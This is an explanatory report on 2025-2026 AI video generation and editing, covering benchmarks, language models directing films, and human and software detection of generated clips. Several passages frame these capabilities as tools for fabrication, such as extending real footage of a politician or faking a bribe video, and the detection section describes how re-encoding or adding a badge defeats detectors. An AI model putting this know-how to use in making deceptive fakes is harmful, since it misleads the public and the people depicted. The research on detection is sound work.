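According to Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO O1 User Guide*, users can edit a video with prompts such as "remove bystanders" and "change daytime to dusk", without drawing masks or setting keyframes by hand. Kling 4.0 can add, alter or delete people and backgrounds, and can change the weather, materials or camera angle. The user can also combine an instruction with a photo, for instance to replace one person in a clip with another. Older face-swapping software replaced only the face and had to be trained by the user, but Kling also replaces the body and clothes and needs no training by the user.

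An editing instruction asks a model to change one thing and leave everything else alone. 智东西, for example, asked MAGI-2 to put a different girl on the video call in the astronaut video while keeping the scene, the camera and the rest of the picture the same. Keeping the rest the same is harder than it sounds, because the model generates a new video whose unchanged parts are supposed to match the original, rather than pasting a new region into the old one. ByteDance's test therefore scores how well a model preserves the untouched regions separately from how well it follows the instruction. ByteDance's team found that Seedance 2.0 still had room to improve on complex edits and on reproducing written text. Small errors in the background matter more in a fabrication than in an advert, since anyone who has the original can compare the two.

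Users can edit in steps when they can look at each result and ask for another change, such as removing a bystander, then making it dusk, then slowing someone's walk. This is much closer to how a director works with an editor than writing one perfect prompt is. But if each round regenerates the whole clip from the previous version, unwanted changes can build up, so it would be better to combine several requests and apply them to the original footage.

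Seedance 2.0 can also extend a clip forwards or backwards. Someone could extend a real video of a politician leaving a building to show a meeting that never took place, and the genuine opening could make the rest more believable. Seedance 2.5 accepts at most 30 seconds of reference video in total, so anyone altering a long interview would have to work through it in short pieces and hide the joins.

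### Steering a scene while it runs

With all of these systems, the user has to wait for a finished clip. Google's Genie 4, announced in October 2026, generates a scene continuously and lets the user change it as it plays. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes it as producing photorealistic worlds from text and image prompts. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that the user can change the weather, move the camera or bring in new people by typing. Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model to generate sound, including dialogue that changes with the scene.

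A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps with complicated requests by breaking them into smaller steps, checking the scene as it develops and changing the remaining steps if the user asks for something new. A person making an ordinary clip does this by hand, watching each take and rewriting the prompt.

Genie 4 is a world model because its next frames depend on what the user does, although it generates the full picture, which Yann LeCun thought a robot would not need. A system that responds in real time has to finish each moment before it receives the next instruction, so it cannot go back and repair a mistake. A model that makes a whole clip at once can adjust the first second to suit the last, as diffusion does at every step.

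Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google calls it an early, experimental model, and longer sessions can still develop visual inconsistencies. At launch only selected testers could use it, and Google planned to open it to AI Ultra subscribers within weeks. Everything it generates carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's software can detect.

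## 2025 and 2026: how closely the result follows the description

A video model has to fill in everything that its user leaves out of the prompt. Ruairi Robinson's prompt for a fight scene specified little besides who the two men were and where they fought. The main objection to Millière's forecast is that a description of ordinary length cannot specify the "very fine detail" of a video, however good the models become.

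### How much a description can settle

A rough calculation illustrates the gap between the information in a prompt and in a video, though each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of several. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. An English word carries perhaps ten bits, so a 200-word prompt holds about 2,000. A ten-second clip at five megabits a second, an ordinary rate for high-definition streaming, takes up 50 million bits even after compression, about 25,000 times as much as the prompt.

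Generating more takes barely narrows the gap. Picking the best of $N$ takes adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so picking one of eight adds at most three. The user would have to compare 1,024 takes to add ten bits, which is about as much as one more word in the prompt would add.

| What the user supplies | Rough information, in bits |
|---|---|
| A choice of one take in eight | 3 |
| A choice of one take in 1,024 | 10 |
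| A ten-word correction | 100 |
| A 200-word prompt | 2,000 |
| A photo of 500 kilobytes | 4 million |
| A ten-second reference clip | 50 million |

The calculation exaggerates the problem, though, because most of the bits in a clip describe things that nobody would specify, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Somebody faking a video of a bribe in an office cares who is in the room, what changes hands and what people say, which might come to 20 or 30 details. The model has also learned what offices usually look like, so the prompt only has to mention what is unusual about this one.

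The user can also watch a take and ask for a change. A ten-word correction conveys far more information than a choice between eight takes, and all of it can be about the one detail that came out wrong. Choosing between takes is still useful for things that are hard to put into words, such as how nervous a man looks when he takes the envelope.

Reference files add much more information, although the model uses only part of it, and they remain the only practical way to specify a private person's face. The 33 bits that are in principle enough to single out one person among eight billion do not describe that person's face.

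*SemComp-Bench* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a generated clip shows what its instruction asks for, using tasks taken from real videos of people making or doing things. In one example, the reference image shows a banknote and the instruction is to fold it into a turtle. The clip has to show the finished turtle, made from that banknote. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, examined 27 frames from each clip. It checked whether the result appeared, whether it fitted the reference image, whether the main objects stayed the same and whether the scene stayed continuous. A clip had to pass all four checks.

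The best model, the open-weight HunyuanVideo 1.5, succeeded 37.8% of the time with the image and a detailed instruction, 4.4% with the detailed instruction alone, and 1.7% with only a brief instruction of up to 30 words. These totals overstate how much the image helped. Most clips made from words alone failed because the scene changed abruptly, and only 13% passed the continuity check. Clips made from the detailed instruction alone fit the reference image nearly as often (61%) as those made with the image as well (71%), while clips made from the brief instruction did so only 10% of the time.

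So a long description could replace much of what the reference image supplied, at least for objects like banknotes. But a vision-language model wrote the descriptions after seeing both that image and the real outcome, and few users would be as thorough.

### Changes, actions and plots

Many prompts ask for something to change during the clip, which the models of early 2025 did badly. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 18 abilities, with about 70 prompts for each ability. To check a prompt about a river changing colour, a vision-language model answered several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the river was mostly blue at the start and mostly brown at the end. To check a plot, the same model described the video, and a language model compared the description with the prompt.

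| What the prompt asked for | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Two people interact, for example by shaking hands | 73.0% | CogVideoX-1.5 |
| The camera makes a given movement | 61.7% | Kling 1.6 |
| Someone performs several motions in a given order | 29.3% | Kling 1.6 |
| An object changes colour, size or texture | 24.2% | CogVideoX-1.5 |
| An object moves to a new place relative to another | 21.3% | HunyuanVideo |
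| A story unfolds in several stages | 12.4% | CogVideoX-1.5 |

OpenAI's Sora scored only 8.1% on changes of colour, size or texture. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this was because captions in the training data rarely describe how things change over time. The scores for plots were very low partly because the models usually made a single shot of ten seconds or less, which is too short for a four-act story.

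Newer models do better, but actions are still harder for them than objects. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 prompts for implausible scenes, such as a house cat barking at a startled mailman. A model cannot get these right by reproducing what usually happens in its training videos. Two people watched every clip and answered questions about whether it matched the prompt, giving the model the benefit of the doubt. Sora 2's clips were correct on 94% of the questions about subjects and 65% of those about actions, and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 92% and 58%. Ordinary scenes should be easier, so these scores probably understate how well the models would handle a fake bribe.

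Order and timing remain weak even when everything in the prompt appears. *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also expressing the prompt's requirements in temporal logic, a precise formal notation for statements such as "the dog enters before the cat" or "the lamp stays on until the man leaves". While the model removes noise from the clip, the software tracks which parts of the video are responding to which words, and at what moment. It scores how well this pattern satisfies the logical statement and adjusts the network's attention to raise the score.

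On 220 prompts, the method raised the success rate of five models by 9.5 to 20 percentage points over ordinary guidance, without further training. Some failures must therefore come from how the software uses the prompt during generation, rather than from gaps in what the model has learned about motion.

The commercial models differ more when a prompt asks for written words in the picture. *Seedance 2.0* reports that ByteDance's model averaged 3.57 out of 5 for short pieces of text in the company's own test, compared with 3.33 for Sora 2 Pro and 2.17 for Veo 3.1. Written words matter for some fabrications, for example when a street sign has to show which town the scene is in.

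### Physics

A prompt also leaves open how fast things move, how heavy they are and what happens when they collide. The Physics-IQ benchmark measures how well models fill in such details by comparing generated clips with film of real experiments. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected and extended the benchmark.

The benchmark has 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. A team filmed each one twice, from three angles, for eight seconds. An image-to-video model receives the frame at the three-second mark and a description of the experiment, and has to generate the remaining five seconds. The software compares the generated clip with the first real take. It measures how closely the two agree on where things move, when they move there and how much they move, and calculates the average squared difference between their pixels.

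Two real takes of one experiment never match exactly, so the score allows for that:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\sum_{M}\min\left(1, \frac{v_M}{r_M}\right) + \min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{pix}}}{v_{\text{pix}}}\right)\right]$$

Here $M$ runs over the three measures of movement, $v$ compares the generated clip with the first real take, and $r$ compares the second real take with the first. The last fraction is upside down because a smaller pixel difference is better. A score of 100% would mean the generated clip is as close to the real event as a repeat of the experiment.

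Rädsch and colleagues found that 69 of the 198 prompts were unclear. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give its speed. HunyuanVideo 1.5 generated a ball that stopped before reaching the duck. Stating that the ball hits the duck gave the model the information it needed. Clearer prompts raised the scores of five of the six models in the study. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new wording stopped it from moving the camera. Some of the apparent physics errors were therefore due to unclear prompts.

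*StrucPhysVideo* (2026), a model trained partly on recordings of robot actions, scored 45.5%, the highest of 17 models in a comparison from 16 September 2026. A model would need to score 100% to match a second take.

The benchmark rewards only what really happened next, whereas a forger needs only a plausible outcome. By March 2025, CogVideoX-1.5 had already scored 80.8% on VBench-2.0's mechanics questions, which checked only whether the clip behaved as expected. Zheng and colleagues partly attributed this to software that rewrote the prompts in more detail. But the models tested often missed the consequences of ordinary actions, showing people biting into food that stayed whole or knives passing through things without cutting them. The best score for avoiding such errors was 38.5%.

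### Sound that fits the picture

A model that generates sound along with the video has more to fill in, since few prompts mention every noise. According to *Omni-Judge* (2026), when the prompt left the sound unclear, Sora 2 sometimes added a narrator and Veo 3 often added background music. Either would be out of place in a clip that is supposed to have been filmed on a phone. The user can ask the model to leave them out, but has to think of it first.

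Even when the sound is right, it can come at the wrong moment. Human raters in *Omni-Judge* gave Sora 2 an average of 4.73 for matching the prompt but 3.41 for matching sound to movement. The figures for Veo 3 were 4.45 and 3.60. In one Sora 2 clip the lips stayed still during speech, and in one Veo 3 clip the hands did not move during the sound of typing. BRITE has similar results for timing, 55% for Sora 2 and 63% for Veo 3.1.

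*Beyond Time Shifts* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 185 prompts about physical events. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 scored highest, and the open-weight LTX-2 was clearly behind. Some Veo 3.1 clips still had obvious faults, such as a dog that barked silently or a golf stroke with the wrong sound. The scores come from an automatic judge that Qian's team trained on about 306,000 human comparisons. It agreed with people on 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so it can separate strong models from weak ones but isn't reliable for small differences.

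### Changing several things and keeping the rest

Editing by instruction seems to avoid underspecification, because the original footage already supplies nearly every detail. The user only has to describe the change, but the model has to leave everything else as it was.

*CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 real videos and 626 instructions. A typical instruction was about 45 words long and combined three changes, for example to a person, the background and the camera movement. A vision-language model answered a checklist of nearly 10,000 questions about the results, and in a sample it agreed with human judges on more than 93% of answers. The strictest score counts an edit as successful only if the editing model made the requested change and the result looks natural. A separate score measures how well the editing model preserved the rest of the video.

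| Model | Edit made and natural | Rest of the video preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 56.9 | 87.9 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 55.2 | 92.7 |
| OmniWeaving | 30.1 | 85.1 |
| Ditto | 26.5 | 58.0 |
| VACE | 9.7 | 81.7 |

All scores are out of 100. Wan 2.7 and HappyHorse 1.0 are closed models, and the other three are open. The preservation score means little by itself, because a model that makes none of the requested changes will preserve the video very well. VACE kept most of the original video but made few of the requested changes, while Ditto made more of the changes but damaged much of the rest of the video.

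The two closed models did well on both scores but failed the strict test on more than 40% of edits. The test covered only ten models and did not include newer ones such as Kling 4.0.

### Language models as directors

A language model can make many of these corrections without a person by writing the prompts, looking at the takes, rejecting the bad ones and joining the rest.

*StudioBench* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 160 briefs for films of one to three minutes, including advertisements, documentaries and music videos. Each model had 33 tools for generating, editing and inspecting pictures, video and sound, and could make up to 200 tool calls. All seven models used the same video generator, which made segments of five or eight seconds, so the differences between films came from the directing. Nobody told the models how to organise the work, but nearly all of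 them made still pictures first, turned these into video, checked the results and mixed the sound at the end.

The average film met 98.1% of its requirements, and 81% of the films met every one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 92.2 out of 100, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 92.0. This is impressive control, but a typical brief for a two-minute video had only about ten requirements, such as the length, the shape of the picture, a named landmark or the absence of a narrator, and left the director to decide everything else.

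The films differed much more in craft, meaning clear pictures, intact bodies and objects, natural motion and lips that matched the words. A vision-language model judged craft too, checking for 73 possible defects. The number of tool calls had little to do with quality, but the better directors were more selective about what they kept. All of the models recovered from most errors that a tool reported, but they often missed obvious visual defects because no error message came with them.

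Longer films have a related weakness in the transitions between shots. *DirectorBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four systems in which a language model plans a long video and calls other models to make it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems averaged 0.71 for giving users what they had asked for, but only 0.256 for transitions, where the best system scored 0.356. A user who describes a story rarely says how each shot should lead into the next, so the system has to decide that too.

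### A feature film made by language models

In the summer of 2026 a hobbyist with a small YouTube channel had language models turn William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland* into a feature-length film. It runs for 1 hour 47 minutes 34 seconds and consists of 849 generated clips. The production used twelve models from five companies.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Storyboard, prompts, code and coordination | Claude Fable 5 |
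| Routine work that had to be of high quality | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Judging the video | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Judging the sound | Whisper |
| Second opinions | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Still pictures for the video models to work from | Nano Banana 2, gpt-image-2 |
| Narration and music | edge-tts, Suno v5.5 |
| Video | Gemini Omni Flash, Veo 3.1 Fast, Veo 3.1 Lite |

Claude Fable 5 could run video generation for hours without supervision. It dealt with software faults, reviewed the other models' output and revised the storyboard. The hobbyist chose the book, approved the work, watched each cut and wrote down what was wrong with it, but did not film, draw or act anything. That is very little for a film of this length, though the notes on one cut typically ran to about 400 lines. If a line has ten words, that is 4,000 words per viewing, twenty times the 200-word prompt in the earlier calculation.

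The models generated 6,358 clips, lasting 51,461 seconds in total. Of that footage, 45,007 seconds were discarded as unusable, leaving about one second in eight for the final cut. At Gemini Omni Flash's price of $0.10 a second, the footage in the film would cost $645.40, and all of the footage $5,146.10. These totals are notional, because the cheaper Veo models made much of the film.

Extra takes also helped less than independent attempts would have. A shot that failed the first time was much more likely to fail the second time, presumably because it was hard for the model. Eight attempts at a difficult shot are therefore less likely to succeed than eight independent ones, and some shots in the final cut still have errors after more than two attempts.

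The video models confused left with right, dropped actions, gave lines to the wrong character and cut away without being asked. Telling them to leave something out rarely worked. The novel's monstrous "swine-things" kept coming out as ordinary pigs, which are common in the training data, because the prompt was not specific enough to rule them out.

The language models made different mistakes:

- Fable's first storyboard was 49 minutes long, although the hobbyist had asked for a feature film and the audiobook lasts five hours. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the storyboard and did not object to the length.
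- Fable tried to fit several actions and some dialogue into eight-second shots, and wrote 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage.
- When a clip came back poor, Fable had trouble judging how bad it was, and whether its own prompt or the video model was at fault.
- The models fixed the most common problems in the notes and then treated the job as finished, so errors from the first viewing were still there at the third or fifth.

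Viewers also noticed that the shots didn't fit together. For example, characters admired a waterfall while facing away from it. The hobbyist called the film a failure as a movie, though good enough for a small YouTube channel. One viewer preferred a series of 20-minute anime episodes that one person had made with Seedance 2 and ordinary editing software, and attributed the difference to more human judgement.

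Commercial productions seem to need a similar number of attempts. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, describes two feature-length AI films, the 95-minute *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*. Each required thousands of generations by hand, followed by heavy editing. Reviewers complained of nonsensical plots, jitter and awkward dialogue. "Thousands" is too vague for an exact ratio, but 2,000 generations for *Hell Grind* would be 21 per finished minute and 9,000 would be 95, compared with 59 for the Hodgson film. The language models therefore saved the human most of the labour without obviously reducing the number of takes.

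The ratio of one second in eight is still better than in 2024, when Shy Kids probably generated at least 20 seconds of video for each second of "Air Head". However, Shy Kids made longer clips and so had more to trim.

### Will a prompt produce a whole film?

Scott Alexander, who won the 2022 bet on image models, has asked on the play-money betting site Manifold whether an AI will be able to turn a prompt into a full, high-quality film by early 2028, which is a much harder task. More than 4,400 people have traded on the question. The implied probability was 26% in April 2026 and 32% in June, according to the list *Markets by Scott Alexander* for the June figure.

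Alexander's example prompt is a request for a 120-minute crossover between *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film must be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, though it need not fool everybody. The system doesn't have to be available to the public, as long as people can confirm that it exists.

Traders have argued about whether a language model that directs several video models would count. One thought it would if a person could make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. By that standard, the Hodgson film would fail because of the hobbyist's notes, even if it were much better.

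The market is a good test of range, realism and how much work an AI can do alone, but a poor test of control. A system that turned one sentence into a superb film would satisfy Alexander, even though the user would have specified almost nothing about the film. Millière's forecast requires that users be able to get the particular scene they want, and a system could do this for ten-second clips long before it could make a good film.

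An automated account on Manifold estimated the chance at 12% to 15%. It argued that sustaining a coherent story, acting and direction for two hours takes different abilities from making a good clip, and that OpenAI's decision to close Sora in March 2026 was a bad sign. FutureSearch also thought success very unlikely on a version of the question that requires at least 90 minutes. It thought the approach most likely to succeed was a system like those in StudioBench, where a language model writes the script and directs models that make short clips.

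Scientific American reported that people who build video models were more hopeful at the end of 2025. Tianwei Yin, who co-developed the video software CausVid, expected systems to generate five-minute videos by the following year and hour-long ones not long afterwards, because a model that generates video frame by frame handles only a small part of the computation at each step. Cristóbal Valenzuela, the head of Runway, said that videos of 60 or 90 minutes with consistent characters and story were not yet possible but would be "soon". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of high-school students making feature-length films in the coming years.

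Clip length in products has grown more slowly than Yin expected, and the longest single clips from Kling, Seedance and MAGI-2 still last 30 seconds. Length may matter less than it seems, since films consist mostly of short shots, and the Hodgson film went wrong mainly within its shots and at the joins between them. The film's maker expects language and video models to overcome these problems by the end of 2027, just before Alexander's deadline.

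## 2025 and 2026: whether people and software can tell

Researchers test realism by mixing real clips with generated ones and asking ordinary viewers which are which. If half the clips are real, someone who guesses will be right about half the time. In five studies from late 2025 and 2026, people were right between 57% and 66% of the time.

### Skill and suspicion

The share of fakes that viewers catch can mislead, because some viewers are more suspicious than others. Suppose Anna and Ben each watch ten real clips and ten generated ones. Anna calls nine of the generated clips fake, but also seven of the real ones. Ben calls three of the generated clips fake and one of the real ones. Each is right 12 times out of 20, or 60%, but a study that reported only the share of fakes caught would give Anna 90% and Ben 30%.

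Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this kind, separates skill from suspicion. It starts from the hit rate $H$, the share of generated clips that a viewer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of real clips that the viewer calls fake:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It gives −1.28 for 0.1, −0.52 for 0.3, 0 for 0.5, 0.52 for 0.7 and 1.28 for 0.9. The sensitivity $d'$ is zero for someone who cannot tell the clips apart. Anna's is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and Ben's is −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76, so they are equally skilled. The bias $c$ is −0.90 for Anna, who leans towards "fake", and 0.90 for Ben, who leans towards "real".

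In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The volunteers identified as fake only 25.2% of the clips that the open-weight model LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video, but they also called 24.0% of the real clips fake. The two rates are nearly equal, so the volunteers could hardly tell LTX's clips from real footage. They caught fewer than half of the fakes because they took most clips of both kinds to be real.

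Across all seven models in the test, the volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. The two rates would be about equal if the volunteers could not tell the difference, so the gap shows a moderate ability to tell, equivalent to being right about 64% of the time. Shykula and colleagues nevertheless describe the 52.6% as near chance, and their subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore".

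### Five studies of generated video

The largest study comes from Runway, the video company behind Gen-2. In January 2026 it published *The Turing Reel*, a test of its new model Gen-4.5 on 1,043 people. The Information reported that Runway thought of the test when its employees began to have trouble telling the model's output from real footage. Runway took the first frame of each of a set of stock videos and had Gen-4.5 continue it for five seconds. It generated each clip once, without replacing bad ones. Each participant judged ten real and ten generated clips.

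Runway's headline was that over 90% of people could not reliably tell the difference. It counted people as able to tell only if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, a poor measure with so few clips. Someone who would be right 65% of the time over many clips would reach 15 in only about one test in four. If every participant had had a 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 8% would have passed by luck, close to the 9.5% who did. The 57.1% average is therefore more informative than the headline. Runway also benefits if its clips pass for real, though its rule against regenerating them made the test harder for its model.

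University researchers ran similar tests:

- Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 US adults on silent clips of everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They matched each one with real footage on the same topic.
- Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people without professional experience of AI, graphics or video on silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds. Five designers had generated several candidates for each clip and kept the best.
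- Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used scenes of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Nine models continued the first frames of real videos, and 20 reviewers judged the results.

| Study | People | Generated clips caught | Real clips recognised | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1,043 | 56.1% | 58.0% | 0.36 |
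| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 64% | 0.53 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.64 |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 60.3% | 71.9% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the overall rates with the formula above. Viewers in every study could tell to some extent, but no group was good at it. Liang's reviewers did best, probably partly because each got practice from making roughly 2,700 judgements. Even they caught only 45.1% of the clips from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, and they called 22.8% of real clips generated. Five reviewers in a row judged 633 of the generated clips to be real, about 4% of the total. A forger could find clips like these by making many takes and showing them to a few friends.

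People can prefer a model's videos and still recognize them as fake. Shykula and colleagues list an arena rating for each model, which is based on blind votes between pairs of models' outputs. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating of the seven, but viewers recognized 76.5% of its clips as generated, compared with 47.5% of Veo 3.1's. People may vote for a clip because it is attractive, and a very attractive clip can look less like a recording.

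In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers caught 43% of the clips that Veo 3 made from words alone and 79% of the clips that started from an image. The comparison is weak because it used only six clips of each kind, and different models made the two kinds. In the *DF26* test, where the same model made both kinds, clips that started from a real frame were much harder to catch for two of the three models. Still, viewers misjudged Veo 3's clips more than half the time, and it made those clips from a description alone.

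Sarfraz and colleagues also reported that viewers generally tended to assume clips were synthetic. Their averages do not support this, since viewers judged slightly under half of the clips to be generated, and exactly half were. The exception was natural scenery, where viewers recognised only about 48% of the real footage as real.

The best evidence that fakes have become harder to catch comes from viewers who judged older and newer ones in the same session. Shykula's volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made mainly with face swaps and software that animates a talking face, but 52.6% of the fully generated ones. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three sets. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged a mix of partly and fully generated clips. They were right 75.3% of the time and did worst on subtle changes to part of the picture. A 2024 meta-analysis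 of 56 deepfake studies put human accuracy near chance, but it combined many kinds of fake and predates all these models.

### Still pictures and voices

People have done better on portraits. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 1,667 adults each judged 20 pictures. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made the AI portraits in July 2025 by copying real photos. Participants were right 85% of the time, and they mistook real photos for AI about as often as they mistook AI portraits for real photos. Accuracy fell from about 88% for people in their twenties to about 66% for people in their sixties.

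These were clean tests on single faces, and image models have improved since, so the result is weak evidence about what people could spot in late 2026 or in a picture of a crowd. Studies also differ in how they treat "unsure" answers. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on fabricated photos as legal evidence, let its 136 participants answer "unsure" and left those answers, 5.4% of the total, out of the accuracy figures. This usually makes people look more accurate, because it leaves out the hardest cases.

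Sarfraz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid in which listeners took a cloned voice to belong to the real person about 80% of the time. This measures likeness rather than realism, because a listener could think a recording sounds artificial and still recognise whose voice it imitates. Likeness is probably more important than realism for somebody faking a phone call from a relative.

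### Five seconds of an animal in action

While these experiments were under way, traders on Manifold were betting on the question *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* It required a clip of one animal in action for five seconds, such as a snake slithering or a whale jumping. Standing or walking was not enough. Most of the animal had to be visible, and the model had to work from text without human help and without reproducing real footage.

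Under the market's rules, a handful of chosen examples would be enough, even if each had taken ten tries. But each clip had to be realistic enough that, if somebody put it in a compilation of 20 clips presented as real animal footage, fewer than 10% of casual but attentive viewers would suspect it.

After OpenAI previewed Sora, the price implied a 93% chance of success. The market's creator, who posts as Jacy, thought that too high and said none of the Sora clips qualified. The price was 66% in September 2024, and the market resolved No at the end of the year. Jacy then opened Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* on the same terms. Traders posted dozens of clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and Jacy explained why several of them failed:

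- A Dalmatian's legs passed through solid objects on an obstacle course.
- A wildlife film showed mostly walking, with only brief bursts of faster movement.
- A jumping whale was on screen for less than five seconds, and its fins looked stiff.
- A snow leopard jumped well on to a mountain goat, but the goat moved like a rag doll.
- A snake in a desert came closest, but the clip was too short and the movement slow and simple.

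This market also resolved No, on 30 January 2026. Eight days earlier, Runway had reported that people did worse than chance on its clips of animals and architecture, with accuracy of 45% to 47%. The two results are compatible because Runway's clips started from a real frame, and the animals in them did not have to be doing anything difficult. The 10% limit is also out of reach in a test like Runway's, because its viewers, unlike the ones Jacy imagined, knew that many clips were generated, and they called 42% of the real ones fake.

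Several of Jacy's objections were about length, which is less of a problem for newer models such as Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5. Liang's reviewers caught fewer than half of the clips from Seedance 2.0, which came out after the market closed. The terms allowed ten tries per clip, so a late-2026 model could probably meet them with an easy animal such as a snake. This is an inference, because the later studies tested crisis scenes and people talking, not fast-moving animals. Fights and collisions between animals would be harder because models still struggle with physical contact.

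### In a feed instead of a test

People who take part in detection studies know that some of the clips are fake. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 40 people watched 20 five-second clips in order to describe them, then 20 more in order to say which were AI-generated. Half of each set was generated. When participants knew that a clip might be fake, they went from watching passively to searching for flaws. Asking people whether a video is fake can also make them suspicious. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of an unaltered video said it had been digitally altered.

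Someone scrolling through a feed is therefore likely to catch fewer fakes than a participant in a study, and to make fewer false accusations. This could change as people see more generated video. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, one group watched clips labelled as AI-generated and the other watched clips made by people. Both groups then watched only videos made by people. The first group doubted these videos more and was less confident in its judgements. Such doubt helps liars who want people to dismiss real footage.

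Detection tests also remove the evidence that would help a viewer most. A clip in a feed comes with an account name, a caption and often other people's replies. Several cameras usually capture a real explosion in a city, so a lone clip of one is suspicious even if it looks real. A fake video of a bribe in a private office is harder to check this way, because nobody would expect a second recording.

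Several of the main studies played their clips silently, so they did not test whether sound makes a fake more convincing or easier to spot. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 people watched pairs of clips with sound and reliably picked the generated one. They were most accurate when they could use the picture. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging a single clip, as people do in a social media feed, because the real clip is there for comparison.

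A person's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Xue and colleagues asked participants to predict their scores before they started. The worst-scoring quarter predicted 59% and got 45% right, while the best-scoring quarter predicted 64% and got 82% right. On average, people also ranked themselves almost 13 percentile points too high. Overconfident people were more willing to share clips they believed humans had made. The study measured what people said they would share, and it cannot show that overconfidence made them more willing.

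### Detection software

Software can find traces of fabrication that people do not see. A detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples of real and fake media. Its main weakness is that it learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and newer generators may not leave the same ones.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They measured how often a detector gave a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 94.3% on a recent set of face swaps and talking faces but 49.8% on the new fully generated clips. The best of the nine scored 69.7% on the new clips.

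Much of this failure came from outdated training data. When the team retrained one detector on clips from a single newer model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its scores on Grok Imagine 1.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 rose above 93%, but its score on Kling 3.0 stayed near 70%. Retraining on LTX 2.3 lowered its average score. Retraining can therefore help a detector catch up with some new generators, but the improvement may not carry over to others. Detectors can also beat people on particular models. Three detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% on the LTX clips that volunteers could not tell from real footage.

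*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a September 2026 review by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, describes the same pattern for still images. The detector FatFormer was right about 98.2% of images in one standard test but 76.7% in another with different generators. Another detector, SAFE, was right about 88.4% of images from unfamiliar generators but 58.6% of images of unfamiliar subjects. Some detectors that look for traces of noise or frequency patterns almost stopped working after the pictures were re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen. The worst of them recognised 0.1% of the re-digitised fakes, although it was right 79.2% of the time overall. Another method, DRCT, still recognised 64.3%.

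Ordinary sharing does similar damage to video. Liang and colleagues imitated it by converting clips to another file format, halving their width and height, cutting the frame rate to eight a second and adding a fake news badge. They then tested language models that other teams had trained to spot generated video. The models caught 46.0% of the fakes in the original files, 29.9% after the format conversion alone and 1.4% after all four steps. Adding only the badge to the converted files, which takes seconds, cut the figure from 29.9% to 14.0%.

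General-purpose language models have improved quickly at telling AI portraits from real photos. Kim and colleagues gave 19 of them the same task as their human participants. In June 2026 the best model only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits, but also labeled 22.7% of the real photos fake. Across the 19 models, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once over six runs, mostly when the practice pictures were different. But Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reported that people still did better than software on face-swapped video.

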